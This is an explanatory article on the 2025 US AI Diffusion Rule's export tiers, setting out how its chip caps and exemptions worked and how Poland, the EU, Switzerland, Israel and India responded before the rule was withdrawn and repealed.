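# Reactions of allies, Gulf states and industry to the 2025 US AI chip export tiers

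## The January 2025 rule and what Tier 2 status meant

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation on exports of the chips used to build and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it in January 2025, in the last full week of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could keep buying chips almost freely, countries under US arms embargoes could buy none, and all others faced a cap. The capped countries included Poland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Several of their governments protested, as did Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and cloud companies such as Oracle and Microsoft. In May 2025, two days before companies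 had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

### Why the United States controls AI chips

Developers train and run the most advanced AI models on very large numbers of specialized processors. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls this computing power a key bottleneck for every major AI company in every country and concludes that hardware offers the most promising way to influence who gets advanced AI. US export rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology or in plants that depend on it.

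Washington restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China as early as 2019 and sales of AI chips to its adversaries in 2022, as the think tank CNAS (2025) recounts. Chips then began to reach China by other routes. In 2023 the Biden administration extended controls to the Middle East and Central Asia, partly for fear of diversion, the resale of chips to buyers barred from having them. Smuggling later appeared in Southeast Asia, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected it to move again, perhaps to India or Latin America, each time Washington closed a region. A worldwide rule was one way to keep smuggling from moving to uncontrolled regions.

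The official case for the rule went beyond diversion. The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites US intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The administration therefore cared where the largest computing clusters were and who ran them, even without smuggling. The White House (2025) wrote in its fact sheet that the country must not "offshore this critical technology", and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". Data-center builders go where power is cheap and subsidies are generous, and without a rule many would have built outside the countries closely allied with the US.

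The third purpose was leverage. A company or government that wanted more than the basic allotment had to accept American security standards and, for large data centers, remove Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain.

These purposes don't always support the same limits. Concern about smuggling alone doesn't easily explain a cap on Switzerland. The cap makes more sense as a way to keep the biggest clusters in the United States or to make Swiss operators agree to US standards.

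### Who was in each tier

The regulation uses country lists to define what are commonly called "Tier 1", "Tier 2" and "Tier 3". The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), puts these 18 in Tier 1, the most favored group, alongside the United States: Canada; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand in the Asia-Pacific; and, in Europe, the United Kingdom, Norway, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would presume denial of any license application for them.

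Tier 2 covered the rest of the world. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Barath Harithas (2025) points out that the tier placed India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen. He infers that Washington applied an unofficial second test, requiring loyal allies to also have export controls and enforcement that matched its own. The White House fact sheet is consistent with this, describing the favored 18 as places with "robust technology protection regimes", but neither it nor the regulation explains the choice country by country.

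Under the regulation, a buyer's status depended both on its location and on where it, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. A Swiss company building a data center in Frankfurt did not qualify for the Tier 1 exemption, and a Chinese company in Malaysia counted as Chinese.

### The country cap, in chips

BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Each Tier 2 country received a total of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval of license applications up to that total, and its policy was to deny applications beyond it. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count toward the cap. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that chips too weak to need a license, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count either.

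An Nvidia H100, the industry's usual yardstick at the time, rates at roughly 15,800 TPP. Dividing the cap by that figure gives about 49,900 chips, which is where the widely quoted "50,000" comes from. The same cap covers only about 22,000 of Nvidia's next processor, the B200 (about 35,900 TPP), or about 13,200 GB300s (about 59,900 TPP). Harithas, who calculated these chip counts, assumes that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years and estimates that the cap would cover about 6,400 of the chips he expects for 2027.

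The computing power a country could import stayed the same throughout, but it amounted to fewer chips and, more importantly, a smaller share of what the leading companies would by then be installing. Whether the cap constrained a country depended on its plans. Fifty thousand H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 older, weaker chips. Most Tier 2 countries had no plans on that scale, but Malaysia clearly did, with about 3.5 gigawatts of data-center capacity projected for 2027.

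A government could as much as double its cap, to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, by signing an agreement with Washington. The White House said these agreements would align a country's export controls, technology security and clean-energy efforts with those of the United States. The regulation included a list for governments that had given such assurances, but it was empty at publication.

It was also unclear how rival buyers within a country would share the allotment. BIS promised a public dashboard showing how much of each cap it had licensed. But CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* asked how the agency would choose among applications that arrived together and exceeded what was left of a cap. It predicted that companies would apply early, before their contracts were final, to hold a place in line.

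### Ways to buy outside the cap

"Country cap" is a slightly misleading name, because three kinds of purchase did not count against it.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer outside Tier 3 | 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year (about 1,700 H100s) |
| Universal validated end user | Companies based in Tier 1 | At most 25% of the company's AI computing power outside Tier 1, and 7% in any one country there; US companies at most 50% outside the United States |
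| National validated end user | Companies based anywhere outside Tier 3 | Per company and per country: about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026, 320,000 in 2027 |

Small orders needed no license. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. A firm could still ask a friendly company with unused allowance to order for it. CSIS doubted that BIS would notice, since the system relied largely on buyers' own certifications.

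A validated end user is a data-center operator that BIS has approved in advance, so it needs no license for each shipment. The universal kind was more generous, because one approval covered data centers in every country outside Tier 3. For example, a US company with universal approval and the equivalent of one million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 of them at home and could put no more than 250,000 outside Tier 1, with at most 70,000 in any single Tier 2 country. Such a company with more than about 713,000 H100-equivalents could alone install more computing power in Poland than the country cap allowed all unapproved buyers there combined.

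National status was the way for an ambitious Tier 2 company to expand. Its limits applied to each company separately, so a country with three approved operators could in principle have hosted about 960,000 H100-equivalents by 2027 on top of its cap. On paper, the rule left room for a large national industry if Washington approved the companies in it. Much of the public argument over "50,000 chips per country" overlooked this.

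The requirements for approval were demanding, though. Operators had to meet the US government's strictest security baseline for civilian cloud services, report their chip holdings twice a year, and build windowless server areas protected by constantly patrolling guards or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response time. The regulation was also inconsistent about whether a Tier 2 government had to reach an arrangement with the United States. One passage provides that the two governments "may" exchange assurances before BIS grants national status, while another makes an arrangement between them a condition of eligibility. Under the second reading, a company whose government had not signed could not qualify, however good its security.

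Harithas expected delay to be a major reason developers would lease their space to American cloud companies that already had universal status. Four US departments would review each application, and a developer with loans to service and empty racks could not wait long.

A well-prepared Tier 2 company could largely escape the limit on chip quantity, but the rule was designed to keep even fully approved companies behind the frontier. The Diplomat (2025) quotes the preamble as setting the national limits at clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the size that BIS thought the most advanced models would need. Validated end users of both kinds also needed special permission to train the most powerful closed models outside Tier 1, though using such models over a network remained allowed.

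### What the same countries could buy before

The 2023 controls required a license for advanced chips going to most of the Middle East and Central Asia. They exempted countries that BIS also listed in its groups of trusted partners, so exports to Israel needed no license. Most other future Tier 2 states had never been under the controls. The table omits Chinese-owned buyers, which needed a license wherever they were.

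| Country | Before the rule | As a Tier 2 country |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | No license, no limit | License above the small-order limit; national cap |
| Israel | No license, no limit | The same new restrictions |
| India | No license, no limit | The same new restrictions |
| Singapore, Malaysia | No license, no limit | The same new restrictions |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | License for any purchase, no fixed limit | Small orders without a license; approval presumed up to the cap, denial above it |

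The rule was a visible loss for the first five countries. For the Gulf states, it changed the form of an existing restriction. Harithas counts the UAE among the countries that might even gain, since it had spent months negotiating individual deals and now had published terms. He slightly overstates the gain when he writes that such buyers could obtain chips without a license up to the country allocation. The regulation still required a license for anything above a small order, with only a presumption that BIS would approve it. It also set a fixed limit, which the Gulf states had not faced before, at which that presumption turned into refusal.

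### Timeline

- **December 2024:** Industry knows the outline of the draft. On 19 December Oracle publishes the first of three blog posts against it.
- **13 January 2025:** BIS announces the rule, which takes legal effect the same day.
- **15 January 2025:** The Federal Register publishes it as an interim final rule, a form that binds first and invites public comment afterwards.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces that it has begun to rescind the rule, a date that Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records, and tells its officials not to enforce it. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, later finds that this was not a final agency action and that the text remains in the Code of Federal Regulations.
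- **15 May 2025:** The original compliance date passes without effect.
- **19 November 2026:** The formal repeal takes effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), it removes most of the rule, restores the earlier license requirements and adds new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

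## Poland and a European Union split between two tiers

When BIS published its country lists, Poland's government had just begun promoting the country as a center for AI. In November 2024 it had announced 1 billion zloty (about €235 million) for the sector, part of it for a Polish language model. Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, reported that in the week before the rule came out, Krzysztof Gawkowski, deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs, told parliament that Poland would lead Europe in building "AI factories", publicly funded computing centers for AI. The lists put Poland in Tier 2. Within two days, a headline in Polskie Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025) grouped it with Mongolia and Nigeria.

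### Warsaw asks for a reason

Polish officials spent the first week asking US officials why Poland was not in Tier 1. Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski (2025), later gave parliament a list of the meetings. On 14 January Polish officials told US embassy staff that the ranking could make the country less attractive to investors. The embassy staff could not say which factors had led to it. The next day the deputy foreign minister, Jakub Wiśniewski, complained to the US ambassador, Mark Brzezinski, and was promised further technical and political talks. On 16 January Polish officials met Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Americans suggested that they might review the decision on Poland but gave no details, and Biden's term ended four days later.

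The ministers were blunter in public. Gawkowski called the decision "incomprehensible" and said the administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). President Andrzej Duda said Poland had been put in a "second basket" of countries that the United States trusted less, and he expected this to hurt Poland. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) collects his and other Polish reactions in translation. The harshest came from Jarosław Królewski, founder of the AI company Synerise, who thought the ranking might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II". Standerski was calmer, telling Polish radio that the limit would not halt AI development in Poland that year or the next but would be a problem in the long term.

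On 27 January, a week into Donald Trump's presidency, the Polish Information Technology Society and two other industry associations asked the new administration to move Poland to Tier 1. They made the request in *A letter from the Polish ICT industry to friends in the United States*, addressed to the US embassy, and accepted the ban on sales to China and Russia. They based their case mostly on the military alliance, noting that Poland guards NATO's eastern flank, faces Russian hybrid attacks, buys many American weapons and sent troops to Afghanistan and Iraq.

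Standerski told Erling of Reuters in March that Gawkowski had raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February. He described the dialogue with the new administration as "very constructive", saw "a big chance" of Poland reaching Tier 1, and noted that consultations would run until 15 May. The White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters, so this optimistic account came only from the Polish side. Poland was still in Tier 2 when BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule.

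### A border inside the single market

The European Parliament's briefing *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 of the EU's 27 members in Tier 2. They included all thirteen countries that have joined the EU since 2004: Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, the three Baltic states, Romania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Malta. The other four were the older members Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

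The tiers conflicted with the EU's single market, in which a dealer in Germany can sell a server to a customer in Poland without a customs check. US export rules continue to apply to a controlled chip after its first sale, and they treat a resale across a border as a new export. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a large shipment from Dresden to Wrocław would have needed a US license, while the same shipment to Paris would not. It was unclear how anyone would enforce this. Euronews (2025) asked whether an importer would have to apply for a license in Austria, and noted that some member states have their own export controls, which the EU does not always mirror.

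Because the rule also considered where a company was headquartered, a Polish operator in Germany would have stayed in Tier 2, while a German competitor there could have bought chips freely. EU law generally forbids member states from treating each other's companies this way.

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement in a *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. Virkkunen, responsible for technology, and Šefčovič, responsible for trade, wrote that it was in America's own economic and security interest for the EU to buy advanced chips "without limitations", and that Europe represented "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". By Standerski's account, Virkkunen telephoned the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to express deep concern. The joint statement does not mention the single market, but Virkkunen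 told Standerski privately on 16 January that discrimination between member states was incompatible with single-market principles and that the EU expected Tier 1 treatment for all of them.

Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU until the end of June 2025. On 28 January the presidency adopted a common line that the rule undermined the digital single market, broke up the EU as a trading bloc and set a dangerous precedent. Poland also urged the Commission to negotiate for the whole EU.

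That aim differed slightly from Poland's own campaign. At the meeting with Center, Polish officials had asked for a change in Poland's favor. Promoting Poland alone would have satisfied Duda's complaint about trust, but it would have left sixteen members behind and moved the border inside the single market without removing it. The Commission had reason to worry about such side deals. *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reported on 11 February that the Commission had asked governments to tell it about any bilateral talks with Washington and was collecting their written comments for a single response. Member states had sent in national positions five days earlier.

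The Commission made no more progress than Warsaw had. On 19 February Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior trade official, appeared before a European Parliament committee whose members were annoyed that he knew so little. "The United States has simply not given us an explanation for their choice", he told them, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy for responding to Donald Trump's trade threats*. He added that talks were on hold because American officials were waiting for decisions on AI policy. Two or three weeks later, however, Standerski described a very constructive dialogue. Perhaps the Poles had better access, the mood had improved by March, or the new administration was friendly to everyone but had decided nothing.

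European industry supported the governments. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), the main association of technology companies in Europe, objected on 14 January that the rule treated EU members and NATO allies unequally. Its formal comment to BIS (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025) is dated 12 May, one day before BIS announced the withdrawal. But Philippe Notton, head of the European chip designer SiPearl, called the controls "very good news" in Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions*, because he hoped they would persuade politicians to invest in alternatives to American hardware. His company stood to benefit from such investment.

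### Guesses at the criteria

The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), a Warsaw think tank, summarized the general official criteria as strong export controls on dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses) and policies that converge with US security and foreign policy. Its *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) questions the omission of so many EU countries on that basis. One EU regulation governs dual-use exports from all 27 members, but national authorities issue the licenses and enforce the rules, so Washington could have judged some authorities weaker than others. If it did, Harithas's inference that the favored countries had to match American enforcement would explain the split, but no US official is on record as having applied this test to Poland.

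Others offered more specific guesses, most of which have obvious counterexamples. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, cited unnamed sources who suspected the cause was either certain leaders' pro-Russian stance or closeness to non-allied countries through which chips could leak. The first might explain Hungary but not Poland or the Baltic states. The second is hard to reconcile with Finland, which was in Tier 1 despite having the EU's longest border with Russia, or with Portugal, which was in Tier 2 although its only neighbor is Spain.

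The analyst Antonia Hmaidi told Euronews that the selection was "baffling". She suggested that Washington may have picked countries more advanced in AI, and called that short-sighted. She said Portugal would not be buying big data centers now but might be in five years.

Krzysztof Szczucki, a Polish member of parliament, asked whether Poland had received its ranking because it had not passed a planned cybersecurity law. The law would let Poland exclude "high-risk suppliers", a term that in European debate mostly means Chinese makers of telecoms equipment such as Huawei. In his reply of 2 March, Standerski (2025) described Poland's cybersecurity spending, its emergency response teams and their cooperation with American agencies, but did not answer the question about suppliers. Szczucki's explanation is somewhat plausible, since the rule pushed large data centers to remove Chinese equipment.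 However, Germany and Spain were in Tier 1 even though they still had Huawei equipment in their mobile networks.

None of these theories explains the whole list. Washington may have used several criteria at once, or based some decisions on intelligence it could not share. Either way, a government that wanted to move up a tier didn't know what it had to change.

### Polish demand against the cap

PISM put the number of advanced AI chips in Poland at around 5,000, mostly in universities and research centers. That is a tenth of the rule's 50,000-chip cap, and chips Poland had already bought did not count toward it. PISM concluded that the short-term consequences were minor and that 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model.

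The cap of 50,000 chips covered all three years together, but some Polish discussion treated it as annual. The member of parliament who prompted Standerski's list of meetings asked about raising the limit to 100,000 chips "annually", and Polskie Radio also reported an annual limit. The government's plans still fitted under the three-year cap. In a letter of 16 February, Standerski (2025) told parliament about upgrades to the Cyfronet computing center in Kraków and about 200 million zloty in the 2026 budget for further centers, chiefly one in Poznań. Poland was also contributing to a European supercomputer, LUMI AI, but it was to be located in Finland.

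The table converts such plans into chips at $25,000 per H100, the price implied by the $1.25 billion estimate for a full cap. The chip counts for Polish budgets are upper limits because they are based on spending the whole budget on chips, and real projects also pay for buildings, power and staff.

| Item | H100s, roughly | Share of Poland's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips in Poland, January 2025 | 5,000 | 10% (not counted) |
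| 2026 budget for Poznań and other centers, 200 million zloty | 2,000 | 4% |
| AI program of November 2024, 1 billion zloty | 10,000 | 20% |
| AI Fund for 2025, 4.5 billion zloty | 44,000 | 88% |
| One planned EU "gigafactory" | 100,000 | 200% |

The AI Fund figure is especially generous. The newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza pointed out that the fund was mainly EU money that Poland was going to spend anyway, and not all of it on AI.

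The cap could have hurt in the case shown in the last row. At the Paris summit, the Commission's president announced €20 billion for AI gigafactories, computing centers of about 100,000 chips each for training the largest models. A single gigafactory would have needed about twice the cap of any Tier 2 member. Its operator could have applied for validated end user status, which had high enough limits, but would have needed Washington's approval. The ten Tier 1 members could have offered a site without that condition. This would have put Tier 2 members at a serious disadvantage in competing for a gigafactory, and it would have affected Poland years before the country had bought 50,000 chips.

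PISM expected the rule's percentage limits to hinder large cloud companies from building in Tier 2 countries. The limits could have affected projects like the data centers Microsoft was developing around Warsaw. Standerski also complained that uncertainty made public procurement hard to plan. He said the map was set only until 2027 and a new administration might arrange the world "completely differently".

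PISM thought that companies limited to 50,000 chips could not create leading models and that Tier 2 countries might have to import such models. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, interpreted the document as a message to such countries to "forget about developing their own superintelligence". That fairly describes the rule's purpose, but it is weaker as a complaint about lost opportunities, since funding for 10,000 chips would not have put Poland at the frontier under any rule. Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) cites a more cautious assessment by the newspaper Rzeczpospolita that the limits exceeded near-term demand but could stifle large projects later, including the planned Bielik language model.

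### The damage to trust

The computing associations conceded in their letter that the limits did not affect any specific AI project at the time, but they called the ranking a "serious blow" to Poles' confidence that the United States counted them among its close allies. An industry lobby usually overstates the commercial damage from a rule it wants changed, so the concession is good evidence that the immediate commercial damage was small. It also helps explain why the Poles kept returning to the word "ally" when they had little to complain about in the numbers. Poland relies on American troops and weapons against Russia, and its exclusion from a public American list of the most trusted countries touched on that dependence, whatever the list was for.

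In their Small Wars Journal article, Ian Murphy and Marceli Hązła blame how Washington communicated the rule. They argue that Poland had no objection to keeping chips from China and that its security relationship with the United States was as close as ever, so an explanation in advance might have prevented much of the anger. This is plausible, but an explanation helps only if the ally can accept the reason. Telling Poland that Washington did not trust its customs service, for example, might not have calmed anyone.

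It is hard to tell how deep the damage went, because the evidence consists of statements, some of them aimed at a domestic audience. Maciej Małecki, an opposition politician, used the ranking to accuse the government of letting Poland become a technological backwater. Murphy and Hązła expected Poland to keep buying American arms and hosting American soldiers, and they point to no Polish decision that the ranking changed.

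### Switzerland's case

Switzerland is outside both the EU and NATO, so it could not appeal to the single market or the alliance. Its Alps supercomputer alone contains 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, about twice PISM's figure for the whole of Poland. Economics Minister Guy Parmelin said he first needed to understand the reasons for the ranking. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* quotes an interview in which he asked, "Is it to slow down development in Switzerland?" Swissinfo reported that he was in contact with the Americans and would try to overturn the decision.

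CH++, a Swiss non-profit that promotes science and technology, calculated that the cap would cover only about 16,500 of the latest chips and that Switzerland's twenty largest companies could easily use up 60% of it. That figure is not directly comparable with the number of chips in the Alps supercomputer, which uses an earlier generation. The cap would have covered enough chips of that generation for more than four further machines of the same size.

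The second claim overlooks the exemption for small orders. Sixty percent of the cap, spread evenly over twenty companies, comes to 23.7 million TPP each, less than the 26.9 million that each could buy every year under that exemption. A few very large buyers could still have caused a shortage, but the average big Swiss company would not have. The national supercomputing center had enough chips at the time but was concerned about a possible upgrade between 2028 and 2032, after the period for which BIS had set a cap.

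Unlike Poland, which protested publicly, the Swiss government hired lobbyists. In April 2025 its economic affairs secretariat confirmed that it had hired the Washington law firm Akin Gump to help it gain full access to AI chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. By then Switzerland had a larger problem with Washington than chips, because Trump had just announced a 31% tariff on Swiss goods. Newspapers reported that the contract also covered any lobbying against the tariff.

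### What Europe got afterwards

The withdrawal in May 2025 gave Poland and the other sixteen members what they had wanted in practice, since BIS never enforced the cap. BIS dropped the tiers for every country, without moving Poland to a higher tier or giving it an explanation. According to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was pleased, in words that closely followed BIS's own announcement.

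AI chip exports came up again three months later in a trade deal between the United States and the EU. Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on its outline in Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, and the European Commission published the text on 21 August as the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). In it, the EU says it intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centers. It also plans to adopt security requirements in line with those of the United States, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, Washington "will endeavour to facilitate such exports" after the EU has adopted those requirements.

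Šefčovič presented this as a "steady supply" of advanced chips for Europe. Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025) read the same passage as suggesting that the United States would withhold the chips until the EU had tightened its safeguards, which the wording allows. But European buyers needed no license for these chips before the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS was not enforcing the rule, so Washington had little to facilitate. The clause mattered mainly as a basis for conditions Washington might set later.

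At $25,000 each, the pledged $40 billion would buy 1.6 million H100s, nearly twice the combined caps of all seventeen Tier 2 members through 2027. It was unclear whether anyone would spend the money. In CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, Pablo Chavez, a technology policy specialist who has worked for Google and Microsoft, found that the pledge had no named buyer, no quantity and no deadline. The European programs that might pay for the chips totaled about $26 billion, much of it for buildings and operations.

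Chavez also suspected that the security clause would effectively revive the tiers. If Washington approved European data centers site by site, with inspections and reports, what looked like Tier 1 access "may still function like Tier 2 treatment in practice". Unlike the tiers, however, the clause applies to the EU as a whole, and site-by-site approval would sort operators by security rather than nationality. That would answer the single-market objection but leave Europe dependent on American permission, which Virkkunen and Šefčovič had also opposed when they asked for chips without limitations.

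On 25 June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to the deal's tariff terms, which set a 15% tariff on most European exports and none on American industrial goods, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). The purchase pledges remained statements of intent. Gijs, Munster and colleagues reported in *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep* (2026) that many of the deal's commitments were proving hard to fulfil, and that a parallel promise to buy $750 billion of American energy had never been realistic.

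The formal repeal in November 2026 did not bring back a division among EU members, since the five countries for which BIS added license requirements are all outside Europe. According to Morrison Foerster, the same regulation contains a new control on chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. That control depends on who the customers are, so it could apply equally to data centers in Warsaw and Frankfurt.

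## Israel and India: security partners placed in Tier 2

The United States placed Israel and India in Tier 2, although its defense relationship with each country seemed to entitle them to a better tier. Israel relies heavily on American weapons, and Nvidia and Intel both develop chips there. The United States calls India a "Major Defense Partner," and both countries belong to the Quad with Japan and Australia.

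Israeli lawmakers responded to the rule with an emergency meeting. The Indian government said very little in public, although Indian companies were planning much larger data centers than anyone in Israel.

### Israel promises to change its own laws

On the day BIS announced the rule, the Israeli business newspaper Globes called it a "severe blow" in *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions*, which correctly gave the cap as 50,000 chips over three years. A longer Globes article the next day, *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?*, wrongly described the cap as annual, a mistake that also appeared in Poland. The article also said that OpenAI and Google would need export licenses for their models in each of 150 countries. BIS's control was narrower. It covered exported copies of certain advanced closed models but not their use over a network.

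Israel's Economy Ministry told Globes that it was developing "legislative tools that will meet current US standards" to improve the country's standing under US regulation. This comes close to admitting that Israeli law fell short, since the ministry proposed to change that law and did not call the ranking unfair or ask Washington to change it.

The gap dated from 2022. In July 2022 the United States and Israel launched a Strategic High-Level Dialogue on Technology, and the White House's *Joint U.S.-Israel Statement on Launching Strategic High-Level Dialogue on Technology* (2022) lists "trusted technology ecosystems" among its subjects. According to Globes, Israel agreed in return to consider ways to keep technology from leaking to American rivals such as China. Orit Farkash-Hacohen, then science minister, and Eyal Hulata, then head of the National Security Council, began the work, which required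 legislation, but it stopped after the Israeli government fell.

By 2025 Farkash-Hacohen chaired the innovation committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, which held the emergency meeting. She warned there, according to Ynet's *Left out of the future*, that the United States was signaling "that Israel is not aligned with its vision for AI" and that the restrictions could damage both the economy and national security. Elad Dvir, a lieutenant colonel who heads AI at the Defense Ministry, said Israel was in talks with the United States about how much freedom of operation it would have. Ynet also reported that the defense establishment was hurrying to buy AI chips before the restrictions took full effect. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May, so buying early was a practical way to avoid the new license requirement for a while.

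The business people at the meeting mostly blamed their own government. Daniel Schreiber, who runs the insurance company Lemonade, said that Israel had not kept pace with AI and called the result a "generational failure". Michael Eisenberg, a venture capitalist, complained of "government ineptitude". If they were right, moving Israel to Tier 1 would have solved only a small part of the problem.

On 27 February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly asked Washington to add Israel, India, Switzerland and other countries to the exempt list, according to Globes' *Microsoft: Exempt Israel from AI-chip export restrictions*. Israel's Economy Ministry had avoided making such a direct public request. Microsoft sells cloud services in these countries and had its own reasons to ask, so its request is not evidence of what the Israeli government wanted. The government's known efforts were the promised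 legislation and the Defense Ministry's talks.

### India avoids a public protest

On 16 January 2025, unnamed Indian officials told reporters, "We are evaluating the impact." Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India's AI Vision* (2025) reported that the commerce ministry and the electronics and IT ministry were studying the rule. Outlook Business's *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* cited reports that the IT ministry had started discussions with other parts of the government. A few days later, Agarwal (2025) reported that India would raise the restrictions with the incoming Trump administration.

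Industry leaders spoke more openly, but their views differed. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, expected little effect in the short term, according to Republic World, but worried that uncertainty over licenses and trade negotiations would hinder large projects later. Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the technology company HCL, was angrier. He said in Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI Export Controls* that the rule brought back "the old licensing regime to haunt us again".

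Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Trump at the White House on 13 February, a month after the announcement. Two passages in their joint statement deal with the subject of the AI Diffusion Rule, though neither names it (PMIndia, 2025). In one, the leaders launched an initiative called TRUST and promised a "roadmap" by the end of the year for building large-scale US-origin AI infrastructure in India. The roadmap was to include cooperation on access to processors and measures to protect the technology. In the other, they agreed that their governments would "redouble efforts to address export controls" and reduce barriers to technology transfer.

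The wording did not commit Trump to anything on tiers, but it helped Indian negotiators. They could now point out that the two leaders had agreed to put large American data centers in India, while the AI Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power American companies could put there.

Officials and executives from both countries made this argument at a meeting that the think tank Carnegie India organized in New Delhi on 10 April. In *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) report that the predominant Indian view was that the rule would obstruct two of the initiative's main goals, building American infrastructure in India and developing AI models there. Participants generally accepted the rule's aims of stopping chip trafficking and keeping the training of AI models out of adversaries' hands, but they wanted Washington to revise the caps to reflect a country's population,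 its adoption of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. India would do very well by those standards. It has more people than all 18 Tier 1 countries combined, yet its cap was the same as Malta's, which made the cap easy to criticize.

It remains unclear whether the Indian government formally asked to leave Tier 2. In July 2025 Asaduddin Owaisi, an opposition member of parliament, asked the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology whether the government had done so and how the rule would affect Indian AI. The ministry's reply, in *Impact of US Restrictions on AI Hardware Exports* (2025, in Hindi), gives the dates on which Washington issued and dropped the rule and describes India's own AI program. It neither confirms nor denies such a request, even though Washington had already dropped the rule.

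### What each country planned to buy

India's main public AI program, the IndiaAI Mission, had a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion). One of its aims was to give start-ups, universities and public bodies cheap access to at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. The mission paid private cloud companies to rent out their GPUs, so it did not need to import all of them itself.

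The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a reply to parliament of 7 February, reports that qualified bidders had offered the mission 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,461 were already running in their data centers. Most of the installed GPUs had presumably arrived before 2025 and so fell outside the cap. About 4,200 remained to be installed, so the rule posed almost no threat to the mission's original target. Earlier, in the Indian press, Mathew (2025) reported an assessment in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* that the cap would not affect a program starting with 10,000 GPUs.

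The mission then grew quickly. In March 2026 Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told parliament that it had 38,231 GPUs, according to Lokmat Times (2026), about 23,800 more than were installed in February 2025. If the added GPUs had all been H100s imported under the cap, this one public program would have used nearly half of India's three-year allotment in just over a year.

Even this would have been manageable because of the exemption for small orders. The mission rented its chips from fourteen companies, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Impact of US Export Restrictions on the Country's Development* (2026, in Hindi). Each could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, or 23,800 in total, which happens to match the increase. Actual purchases were surely lower than that, though a company buying newer, faster chips would have reached its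 limit with fewer of them. Still, the public program alone gave India little reason to fear the cap.

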